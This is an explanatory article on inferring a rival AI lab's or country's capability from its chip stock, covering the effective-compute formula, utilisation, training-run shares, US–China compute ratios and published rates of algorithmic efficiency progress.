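# Estimating a rival's AI capability from its chips: how training efficiency differs between labs

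## What a chip count can and cannot tell about a rival's AI

AI chips are processors that do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. Developers need them in enormous numbers, a handful of firms design most of them, and governments restrict their export, so outsiders can estimate a rival's stock of chips even when they can learn little else about its AI programme. Analysts in governments and research institutes use these estimates to judge how capable a foreign company's or country's AI could be. The main case is the United States and China.

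A chip count is itself an estimate. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines earnings reports, company disclosures, analyst coverage and press reports on five vendors (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei). It puts the world total at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as their common unit. An analyst with a similar figure for one rival must still judge how capable its best model could be, without being able to inspect its laboratories.

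### The formula

The inference runs from chips to computation, from computation to something that allows for the lab's skill, and from there to capability:

$$E = N \times s \times u \times t \times f \times r \qquad\qquad C = k \ln E + b$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips the rival can use, $s$ the peak speed of one chip, $u$ the fraction of that peak the chips reach in practice, $t$ the length of the training run, and $f$ the share of the chips used for that run. The product of these is the model's training compute. The factor $r$ is the lab's training efficiency relative to some reference lab, $E$ is effective compute, and $C$ is capability. Analysts get the constants $k$ and $b$ from models whose compute and capability they already know.

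Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A chip's speed is given in FLOP per second, and the size of a training run in total FLOP. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. A chip runs faster when it stores each number in fewer bits, so the speed used in an estimate has to match the number format of the training run. A lab may train in 16-bit numbers, in which case the 8-bit speed would be too high.

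Chips rarely run near their peak speed, because they wait for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database of models, puts typical utilisation at 30–50% for large training runs. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended assuming 30% for language models, but said they were unsure which rate is best.

$N$ is harder to estimate than it looks, because a chip's location or owner may not reveal who uses it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) placed about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in the United States and 15% in China, but noted that many of those machines serve remote customers through the cloud. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use.

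The estimate also depends on $f$, the share of a lab's chips used for the training run. Labs also use chips for experiments and for serving users, and according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), most compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments. Training compute usually includes only the FLOP that went into the final version of a model, so it excludes experiments and failed runs. An analyst who knows nothing about the split can still set $f$ to 1, which gives an upper limit on the compute that a rival with $N$ usable chips could have put into a run of a given length. This limit is the firmest conclusion that a chip count supports, but the actual figure can be far lower.

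When a developer publishes the details, the calculation takes one line. OpenAI reported that its image model ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, an older chip with a peak of 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation:

$$2{,}500 \text{ days} \times 86{,}400 \text{ s/day} \times 1.25 \times 10^{14} \text{ FLOP/s} \times 0.3 \approx 8.1 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP}$$

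OpenAI had supplied the chip-days and the chip type, which left only the utilisation and the number format to assume. For a rival that publishes nothing, every factor is a guess, and the guesses for $f$ and $r$ are usually the least reliable.

Models also use compute at different stages. In pre-training, which long took most of the training compute, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks, is rewarded for success, and adjusts. Developers use this stage to build reasoning and the ability to act over many steps. A trained model then uses inference-time compute to answer questions, which for a "reasoning" model can include a long chain of working before the reply. The formula above covers only training, so it leaves out inference-time compute, which a model's test scores often depend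 on.

### From training compute to capability

Two labs with the same training compute do not get the same model, because one may have better algorithms, cleaner data or more experienced engineers. The factor $r$, training efficiency, combines these differences. Other writers call it algorithmic efficiency or software quality. Its unit is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match an improvement without using it. If a new way of filtering data lets a lab reach a level of performance with $10^{25}$ FLOP that used to take $3 \times 10^{25}$, the compute-equivalent gain is 3, and the lab's effective compute is three times its actual compute.

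In an essay on software progress for Epoch AI's newsletter, the writer concedes that one of his own earlier papers in effect set $r$ to 1 by giving every lab the same software quality at any one date. He calls that assumption "clearly false".

Researchers can estimate $r$ from published models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted the benchmark scores of 809 language models to their training compute, release period and developer. They found that a tenfold rise in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer. A developer whose models have log-odds 0.79 higher at equal compute therefore performs like a typical developer with ten times the compute, so a lab's skill can be expressed as a multiplier on its FLOP. They attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to scale, which is the best argument for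 counting chips, but they also find that two models from the same firm can differ more than 40-fold in efficiency.

For the last step the analyst needs a scale of capability. Single benchmarks serve badly, because models soon reach the top of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, instead gave each model one capability number $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$, and modelled the score as

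$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100% and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply it rises. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. They fitted all the numbers at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On the resulting scale GPT-4 stands at 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, at 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI keeps up to date, uses the same method with different units.

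A single index cannot measure everything a model can do. Anthropic's Claude models score higher than the fit predicts on a coding benchmark and lower on one that tests images, while Google's Gemini models show roughly the reverse. An analyst therefore can't rely on the index to rank two labs correctly on one particular skill, such as breaking into computer networks.

Capability on this scale rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, $C_m = k \ln F_m + b$, where $F_m$ is the model's training compute. To find $k$ free of changes in method, Ho and colleagues looked inside three generations of Meta's Llama models, each a set of different sizes with the same training recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Efficiency enters their version through $b$. A rival with a higher $b$ than the reference lab reaches the same capability with less compute, and a little algebra turns the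 difference into the multiplier in the formula:

$$r = \exp\!\left(\frac{b_{\text{rival}} - b_{\text{reference}}}{k}\right)$$

These numbers let us convert compute into time. Ho and colleagues find that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. Tenfold compute adds $0.168 \times \ln 10 \approx 0.39$ units, or about eight months of progress at that pace. Doubling the chips, with everything else fixed, adds about two and a half months. Analysts express such differences as a lag, the number of months a rival takes to match a capability after it first appears in a leading model.

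The conversion from compute to months is rough. The three Llama generations gave values of $k$ from 0.12 to 0.20, which makes tenfold compute equivalent to between six and ten months of progress, and the constant rests on only twelve models. Progress also seems to have sped up in 2024, and when progress is faster, the same capability gap amounts to fewer months.

The straight line also assumes that $r$ is the same at every scale. In the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), much of the measured gain from better algorithms depended on how much compute was used to train the model. A lab with few chips may therefore gain less from the same techniques than a competitor with more chips.

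### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Training efficiency improves several-fold a year by most estimates, so an analyst has to estimate $r$ for a particular date as well as a particular lab. People use "algorithmic progress" for two different quantities, and confusing them leads to bad forecasts. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the minimum training compute needed to reach a capability that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is the yearly gain in the best models' capability from better algorithms and data, at fixed compute.

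Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate the difference between catch-up and frontier progress. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out seven and a half months later. The newer model did better on the benchmarks, though it took about $7.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train, about a tenth as much as the older one. This comparison measures catch-up progress but not frontier progress, which would be how much a lab could have improved on the world's best model over the same period without using more compute.

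Catch-up is easy to measure, since it takes only release dates, scores and compute estimates. Frontier progress is harder to measure, because it requires estimating what last year's methods would have achieved with this year's compute. Labs that are catching up also have help that frontier labs lack. Once a strong model exists, they know that such a model is possible, learn some of how it was made, and can train on its outputs, which is called distillation. According to a footnote in Epoch AI's essay on software progress, distillation breaks the simple idea of effective compute. If nobody has trained a model on more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, distillation lets a lab reach the existing level with less compute, but it does not let a lab with $10^{25}$ FLOP go past that level.

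So the right rate depends on what the analyst has to predict. The catch-up rate is the one to use for predicting whether a rival with few chips will soon match today's leading models. Whether the rival could take the lead depends on the rate of frontier progress, and an analyst who uses the catch-up rate for that question will overrate its chances. In the Qwen comparison, the smaller model also costs more to run on the same tests because it writes far more text to reach each answer, which offsets part of the saving in training compute.

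### Why the errors compound

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks. Epoch AI's estimates, which are partly speculative, put R1's training compute at about a tenth of o1's. Anyone who had estimated DeepSeek's compute correctly but assumed it trained models as efficiently as OpenAI would have expected a clearly weaker model.

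The formula multiplies its factors, so their errors multiply too. For example, an analyst might know the chip count to within a factor of 1.5 either way, utilisation to within 1.3, the share of chips on the run to within 3, and relative efficiency to within 3. If every estimate is off by the full amount in the same direction, effective compute is wrong by a factor of $1.5 \times 1.3 \times 3 \times 3$, or about 18. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel. Their logarithms combine as the square root of the sum of squares, so the overall uncertainty is a factor of about 5 either way. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, this is about six months of frontier progress in each direction, not counting uncertainty in $k$.

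Assuming that errors in the two factors, training efficiency and the share of chips used for the main run, are independent is optimistic. A lab short of chips may devote a larger share of them to its main run and also work harder on efficiency, so an analyst who misjudges the shortage would get both factors wrong in the same direction.

If the analyst learned the exact number of chips, the combined uncertainty would fall from a factor of about 5.1 to about 4.8. If the analyst instead narrowed the uncertainty in relative efficiency from a factor of 3 to 1.5, with the chip count as uncertain as before, the combined uncertainty would fall to about 3.5. With uncertainties like these, a better chip count is useful mainly when the existing one could be off by several-fold, for example because the rival smuggles chips or rents them abroad.

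## From a stock of chips to the compute behind one model

The first five factors of the formula, multiplied together, give a model's training compute. Take a run that uses all of a stock of 200,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days, at a peak of about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second each and 33% utilisation:

$$200{,}000 \times 10^{15} \text{ FLOP/s} \times 0.33 \times 90 \text{ days} \times 86{,}400 \text{ s/day} \approx 5.1 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}$$

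The example is slightly larger than GPT-4.5's training run is likely to have been. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, and Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona and a third party's estimate to work out that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. At 33% utilisation, that gives $1.0 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP with every value at its low end and $4.7 \times 10^{26}$ with every value at its high end. The same estimates put GPT-4o at 1 to $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the example.

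Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and budgets have grown since. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about 50 billion dollars to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. At 2 dollars per chip-hour, the example run would cost about 860 million dollars, less than 2% of the 2026 commitment.

### Peak speed, utilisation and time

Converting chips to H100-equivalents is the easiest step because chip makers publish peak speeds. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists peak speeds at 16-bit precision, in trillions of operations per second: 989 for the H100, 2,250 for Nvidia's newer B200, 752 for Huawei's Ascend 910C and 376 for the older Ascend 910B. So 200,000 H100-equivalents could be 88,000 B200s, 263,000 910Cs or 526,000 910Bs. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of the 910B in 2024.

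Counting chips without converting them to computing power will overrate a rival with older hardware. China's share of the world's new AI chips between 2022 and June 2026 was 18% by number but under 10% by computing power, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*.

The compute estimate can be about 50% higher if it assumes 8-bit rather than 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, has a peak of $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second in 16-bit numbers and $1.513 \times 10^{15}$ in 8-bit numbers. Often only the lab can say which format it used.

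Utilisation is less certain than peak speed. An H100 reaches only 70–75% of its peak even on large matrix multiplications, the operation that suits it best, and averages much less over a whole training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% for pre-training on H800s. That is below Epoch AI's usual range because the H800 matches the H100's peak but moves data more slowly. Converting by peak speed counts an H800 as a full H100, so the analyst has to lower $u$ to account for the slower data transfer. At 15% utilisation, the estimate for the example run falls from $5.1 \times 10^{26}$ to $2.3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP.

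Reinforcement learning uses chips even less fully, since the model spends much of the time generating answers. Denain and Wu put utilization at 5–20% in their text and 1–10% in their appendix. This matters because American firms now spend more than half of their compute on such techniques, according to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

The performance of Huawei's chips is harder to estimate. In DeepSeek's tests, the 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance. Blablová and Rahman take this to mean 60% of the H100's theoretical peak, or 593 trillion operations per second, which would be about 80% of the 910C's own peak. If DeepSeek was comparing it with what an H100 achieves in practice, the figure would be nearer 435 trillion, or 58% of the 910C's peak. Blablová and Rahman also report that large clusters of Huawei chips have had poor utilisation.

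The length of the run can change the compute estimate by a factor of almost two, judging by the range of 90 to 165 days for GPT-4.5. A lab can get more FLOP from the same chips by training for longer, but it then has to wait longer for its model while competitors release theirs.

### The share of the chips behind one run

Outsiders can use data sheets to estimate chip speed and satellite images to estimate cluster size, but they have almost nothing from which to estimate $f$, the share of a lab's chips that one run uses. The best evidence comes from company spending. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, OpenAI's compute bill for 2024 included about 5 billion dollars for research and development (R&D) and 1.8 billion for serving users. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), disclosed their R&D compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain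 and Wu estimated the FLOP behind each firm's released models, converted it to dollars at 1.50 to 3 dollars per chip-hour, and compared the result with the R&D total.

| Lab | Period | R&D compute spending (millions of dollars) | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 5,000 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | 141 | 22.6% |
| Zhipu | July 2024 to June 2025 | 216 | 12.3% |

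The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the firms never released. A failed run uses as much compute as a successful one of the same size and leaves no model for outsiders to see.

All three percentages are uncertain. OpenAI's total is based on documents it showed investors in September 2024, which included a projection for the last quarter, and on Epoch AI's guess that OpenAI was spreading its research costs over two years. If it was spreading them over three, R&D compute was 6 billion dollars. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a model that may have cost anywhere from 5 to 51 million dollars to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, but Denain and Wu consider that too low because they could not also subtract the research behind those models. Zhipu's R&D figure excludes hardware the company owns, so its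 share is probably a little too high.

These are also shares of spending. Chips are less busy during experiments than during final runs, because researchers wait between runs, debug and restart failed jobs. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

An analyst has no good reason to assume a high $f$ just because a rival is behind the frontier. Such a lab might need fewer experiments, because it can learn from the leaders what works, and so put a larger share of its compute into its final runs. But the sample has only three firms, and while MiniMax fits this idea, Zhipu does not.

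Labs also use some of their chips to serve users, and that share differs even more between labs. It was about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. For Anthropic in 2025 it was about 40%, based on Epoch AI's estimates of $4.1 billion for training models and $2.7 billion for serving them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $4 billion on serving users from August to December 2025, more than twice what it spent on serving them in all of 2024. Justin Lin, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that daily demand took "the vast majority of our compute" (eWeek, *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race*, 2026).

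These yearly shares cannot go straight into the formula, because $f$ is the share of chips during the run and $t$ already accounts for how long the run lasts. If $a$ is the share of a year's compute that one run took, then

$$f = a \times \frac{365}{t}$$

with $t$ in days. Take GPT-4.5. The middle of Epoch AI's ranges for chips, days and price comes to about 390 million dollars, or 6% of the 6.8 billion that OpenAI spent on compute in 2024. The run lasted about 122 days, a third of the year, so it would have occupied about 17% of OpenAI's compute while it ran. The true share was probably somewhat higher, as OpenAI's compute was growing and the run seems to have ended in September. A lab that had 200,000 H100-equivalents in total and divided them the same way would train its largest model with about $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, against $5.1 \times 10^{26}$ if it used every chip.

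The share of a lab's compute that goes to a model's final training run also changes from year to year. OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, yet Epoch AI concludes that the final run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5. An analyst who had scaled up the earlier run in line with OpenAI's budget would have wrongly predicted an increase.

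### Why a national total says little about one lab

A country's chips are divided among many firms, and each firm can train only on the chips it has. Export controls therefore affect a whole ecosystem more easily than any single training run, as RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues.

Huawei's planned output shows how little of a large total may go to one model. Blablová and Rahman calculate that the Ascend chips Huawei planned to make in 2025 could in theory perform $10^{28}$ FLOP a year, about twenty times the example run. In 90 days that is $2.5 \times 10^{27}$, and at 33% utilisation $8 \times 10^{26}$. They describe an industry split between dozens of developers. If two dozen shared the chips equally, each could perform $3.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in the 90 days. A lab that put a sixth of its chips on one model would train it with about $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, only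 a little more than R1 took. Developers do not share chips equally, so the largest would have more compute than this.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated the same 15% share for China as *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, and estimated that DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024. By the same estimate, Google, probably the American company with the most compute, had about as much as all of China. In the group's scenario for 2027, China pools two-thirds of its chips in one national project while American firms stay separate. The leading American project then has only 1.5 to 2 times the compute of the Chinese one, although the United States as a whole has five times as much as China.

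### The competing US–China ratios

Published comparisons of American and Chinese compute range from about 4 to 1 to 100 to 1, mainly because they compare different things. The most quoted ratio is 16 to 1, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* says it compares the compute available to the top American labs with that available to Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. The Institute uses this ratio to estimate an American lead of about 13 months, before allowing for distillation. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, instead gives 16 to 1 as the ratio between the two countries, and Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, calls it an advantage in training compute. The claim about training compute is much stronger, because the two sides may give different shares of their chips to training.

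Lin's estimate of one to two orders of magnitude has changed in the same way. eWeek reports it as a comparison between the resources of American and Chinese labs, while The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* applies it to American infrastructure as a whole.

The table also includes ratios between national totals and financial comparisons. One of the ratios comes from *America and China*, a November 2026 Hoover Institution essay by Dan Wang. Some of the financial comparisons use the Stanford AI Index's investment figures, taken from The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

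| Ratio, US to China | What it compares | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| about 16 to 1 | Compute available to the top labs, with foreign rentals | Institute for Progress, in ChinaTalk |
| 10 to 1 up to 100 to 1 | Compute of individual labs, January 2026 | Justin Lin, in eWeek |
| 5 to 1 | Advanced AI chips in each country, 2024 | AI Futures Project |
| about 7 to 1 | National compute capacity, November 2026 | Hoover Institution |
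| more than 7 to 1 | New computing power delivered to each country, 2022 to June 2026 | Epoch AI, in Banyan Hill |
| about 50 to 1 | AI computing power that each country produces | 80,000 Hours |
| about 4 to 1 | Company spending on AI chips, 2025 | AI Futures Project |
| about 7.5 to 1 | Projected capital spending of the largest technology firms, 2026 | Goldman Sachs, in Heffernan |
| more than 10 to 1 | Compute spending of Anthropic against MiniMax and Zhipu combined, 2025 | Epoch AI |
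| 23 to 1 | Private investment in AI, 2025 | Stanford AI Index, in The Next Web |

Estimates of the national totals agree fairly well, putting America's at five to seven times China's. Comparisons between individual labs give higher ratios, but both can be right. The AI Futures Project's shares give 5 to 1 between the countries and at least 15 to 1 between Google and DeepSeek. The Hindustan Times reports that each of America's technology giants has a larger stock of advanced chips than all of its Chinese competitors combined.

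Rented chips also explain part of the disagreement. Epoch AI bases its delivery figures on customs records and production data, so it counts a server in Malaysia toward Malaysia's total even if a Chinese lab is using it. The Institute for Progress instead counts that server toward the Chinese lab's total.

Spending ratios need an adjustment for price. The AI Futures Project estimates that export controls raise the price of compute for Chinese companies by about 60%. If American firms pay the lower price, a spending ratio of 4 to 1 becomes about 6 to 1 in compute, close to the ratio of the national totals. The investment ratio is a poor guide because investors' money also pays for salaries and offices, and the private total leaves out China's government funds. The production ratio would matter most if China lost access to foreign chips, but 80,000 Hours expects American chips to still supply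 about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power at the end of 2027.

Of these estimates, the Institute's ratio of 16 to 1 is the closest match for a comparison of two labs, but it is an average over several labs on each side. Lin's range is a spoken estimate with no published method, though he runs one of the labs concerned and had seen its shortage firsthand.

### Chips that the count misses

Smuggled, rented and domestically made chips all cause errors in $N$. An error too small to matter in a national total can be very large for one lab. Blablová and Rahman report that about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024 and that smugglers probably brought in tens of thousands of more powerful ones. The smuggled chips would be only a few percent of the total. But if 30,000 of them, each as fast as an H100, went to a single developer, a 90-day run at 33% utilisation would use $7.6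 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about 19 times the compute behind R1.

Renting is harder to detect than smuggling because the chips never enter the country. According to 80,000 Hours, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, which held training data for about 300 servers they had rented there. If each server held eight H100s, those 2,400 chips could have performed $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in 90 days, which is again more than it took to train R1.

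This kind of access can also disappear quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relays a Reuters report from late 2026 that Zhipu had delayed its releases after losing access to advanced chips, while the US government was tightening its rules on renting to Chinese firms.

Estimates of Huawei's chip stock depend on whether they count finished chips or dies, the pieces of silicon that chips are built around. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC shipped an estimated 2 million or more Ascend 910B dies to shell companies acting for Huawei, ten times the number of finished 910Bs that Huawei reportedly made in 2024. A die must be joined to fast memory to become a usable AI chip, and China cannot make enough of that memory, so the die count is only an upper limit on the number of usable chips.

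### How a mistake shows

The formula also works in reverse. An analyst who has a figure for a model's training compute $F$ can solve for the share of the lab's chips that the run would have needed:

$$f = \frac{F}{N \times s \times u \times t}$$

If $f$ is above 1, something is wrong, because no lab can use more chips than it has. Suppose someone claims that MiniMax trained a model with $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in 90 days. MiniMax rents all its R&D compute, and its 141 million dollars would have kept about 8,000 H800s running all year at 2 dollars per chip-hour. The claimed run needs 200,000 H100-equivalents, so $f$ is about 25. Even if MiniMax had spent all 141 million dollars on a single run at 25% utilisation, it would have reached only about $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

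The analyst must then work out which number is wrong. If the training compute was estimated from the model's test scores, it is the first number to doubt, because distillation or better methods may have produced the same scores with less compute. Otherwise, the lab may have chips that are missing from the count.

The argument over DeepSeek's costs came from comparing two numbers that measured different things. Early reports said that DeepSeek had trained its model for 6 million dollars, while the AI Futures Project cites a later analysis that put the real cost nearer 1.6 billion dollars. At 2 dollars per chip-hour, 6 million dollars buys 3 million chip-hours, which yield about $2.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP at 25% utilisation. That is within a factor of 1.5 of Epoch AI's estimate for R1, so 6 million dollars is believable as the price of one final run. The 1.6 billion figure appears to cover DeepSeek's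 accumulated stock of chips, and it is the better guide to what a competitor would need to do the same work from scratch.

A claim that passes this check may still be false. In 2025 social media users claimed that DeepSeek had trained R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend 910B, but nobody confirmed it. Matching R1's training compute would take about 5,500 of these chips running for 90 days at 25% utilisation, similar in scale to the runs of several thousand chips that Huawei has disclosed. Ten times that compute would take about 55,000 chips, more than a quarter of the 910Bs that Huawei reportedly made in 2024.

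## How fast training efficiency improves each year

Measurements of a lab's training efficiency go out of date quickly. An analyst might measure how much capability a rival got from its compute using a model released eighteen months ago. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, the rival can now get about 5 times as much from the same chips. If it improves 10-fold a year, the rival can get about 32 times as much. Published estimates of the yearly improvement include both rates and range from under 2-fold to about 60-fold.

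Most estimates of this rate measure how much the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls each year. The best known comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and others, which used data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), as reported in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That is a yearly improvement of $2^{12/8.4}$, or about 2.7-fold (interval 1.8 to 6.3), which analysts usually round to 3.

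That figure is now dated because its data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training. For later models, researchers have either fitted lines through the most efficient models or used a formula to separate the effect of compute from the effects of other factors.

### Fitting a line through the most efficient models

The line method needs only release dates, scores and compute estimates. Aaron Scher used it in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, on models released between March 2023 and September 2025. He took training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and set thresholds at 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 65. For each threshold, he kept only the models that reached it with less compute than every earlier model that had reached it. He then fitted a straight line to the base-10 logarithm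 of their compute against release date. If the line falls by $s$ a year, the compute needed to reach that threshold shrinks by a factor of $10^s$ a year.

At the threshold of 20, for example, 51 models qualified and eight of them set a new low for compute. Across those eight, compute fell 8.6-fold a year (0.93 powers of ten). Other thresholds gave rates from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, and the median was 16-fold. Scher also took a weighted mean, which came to 57-fold and which he rounds to 60. It gives no weight to the four highest thresholds, where at most two models had set a low. Much of the difference between the mean and the median comes from the threshold of 45, where compute fell by 4.48 powers of ten a year. Without that threshold, the weighted mean would be about 25-fold.

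The method picks the lowest compute figure at each level, so it is sensitive to underestimates, while overestimates usually drop out. Early versions of the analysis gave an improvement of about 200-fold a year, until Scher corrected the figures for a few models. The result also depends heavily on the first model on each line. At level 45, that model is xAI's Grok 3, which used a very large amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less, a gap too large to come from a week of efficiency improvements.

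A commenter on the post argued that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B drove the results. The commenter said their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for poor methods, so any normal model that followed looked like a huge advance. Scher replied with a leave-one-out test, removing each record-setting model in turn, recomputing the records and refitting the line. At 45, the slope never fell below 3.5 powers of ten a year. When he removed both disputed models, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted mean fell from 57-fold to 44-fold.

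The commenter withdrew the claim about those two models, but still thought the drop in the mean was large for so little data and preferred the median. In the leave-one-out test at the threshold of 10, removing a single model could move the slope anywhere from 0.06 to 7 powers of ten a year. Scher's reply deals with the two suspect models but not with this wide spread, so the median of 16 is a safer summary than the 60 in his title. Newer models are also more likely to have trained on material close to the benchmarks, and many of them use extra inference-time compute to get their scores. Scher's own overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

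He checked the rate against the two Alibaba models that illustrated catch-up progress earlier. A tenfold fall in training compute over seven and a half months is

$$10^{12/7.5} \approx 40$$

per year. By Scher's calculation, a 60-fold rate would have brought the requirement down to the newer model's compute in 7.1 months. At 16-fold it would have taken about ten months, and at 3-fold about 25. The base versions, before the training that turns them into assistants, scored about the same as each other, so better post-training can't explain the whole saving. Scher chose the pair partly because both models were near the efficiency record when they came out, however, so it shows how fast catch-up progress can be and says little about the average.

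DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after an estimated $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP of training. Scher also predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would reach 65 with about $1.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, a twentieth as much, and gave an 80% interval of $1.9 \times 10^{22}$ to $1.9 \times 10^{24}$. The date has passed, but checking the forecast requires scores from the version of the index that Scher used, and he expected its mix of benchmarks to change. It also requires an estimate of the training compute of every small model that might qualify.

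Even a clean result would be a weak test. A 3-fold fall, the historical rate, would give $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which is inside Scher's interval. The commenter who had criticised the method forecast $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, so close to Scher's number that it would be hard to tell from the outcome which of them was right.

### Separating compute from efficiency with a formula

The second method returns to the straight line of Ho and colleagues, $C_m = k \ln F_m + b$, and treats the growth of $b$ over time as progress in training efficiency. With $k$ fixed at the Llama average of 0.168, they subtracted $k \ln F_m$ from every model's capability, which left its $b$, and fitted a line to $b$ over time for the models that led the field when they came out. The line rose by 0.297 a year:

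$$\exp\!\left(\frac{0.297}{0.168}\right) \approx 6$$

The compute needed for a given capability fell about 6-fold a year, with a range from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. Fitting the line to the models with the highest $b$ at each date, instead of the most capable ones, gave a 9-fold drop a year.

The result depends heavily on $k$. If $k$ is low, meaning extra compute adds little capability, better methods must account for more of the observed improvement. The Llama 3.1 models give a $k$ of 0.12 and a rate of 20-fold a year, while the Llama 2 models give 0.20 and only 4-fold. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. The central estimate fits what is known about compute growth. Leading models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, so if 0.30 came from efficiency, the other 0.25 would need compute to grow about 4.5-fold a year. The *International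 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates about 5-fold growth for the largest models.

Ho and colleagues also tried the line method in an appendix. It gave results from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, and they called it quite unreliable because they had too little data. Scher objects that their main estimate leaves out distilled models, since a lab that is catching up can use existing models to train its own. That is a good objection for measuring catch-up progress, but Ho and colleagues wanted to relate capability to the compute of the final run, and a distilled model also benefits from compute that someone else used.

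A third group replaced the capability index with the time horizon, the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assumed that the logarithm of the time horizon $Y$ rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, with slope $\gamma$. If $g$ stands for yearly growth in logarithms, progress in efficiency is what remains after compute has had its share:

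$$g_{\text{efficiency}} = \frac{g_Y}{\gamma} - g_{\text{compute}}$$

The paper tested the straight line on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, where the training recipe stays the same within each family while the compute changes. After allowing each family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope for both families explained 91% of the remaining variation, though the fit flattened for the largest models. The paper estimates progress of about 3.5-fold a year.

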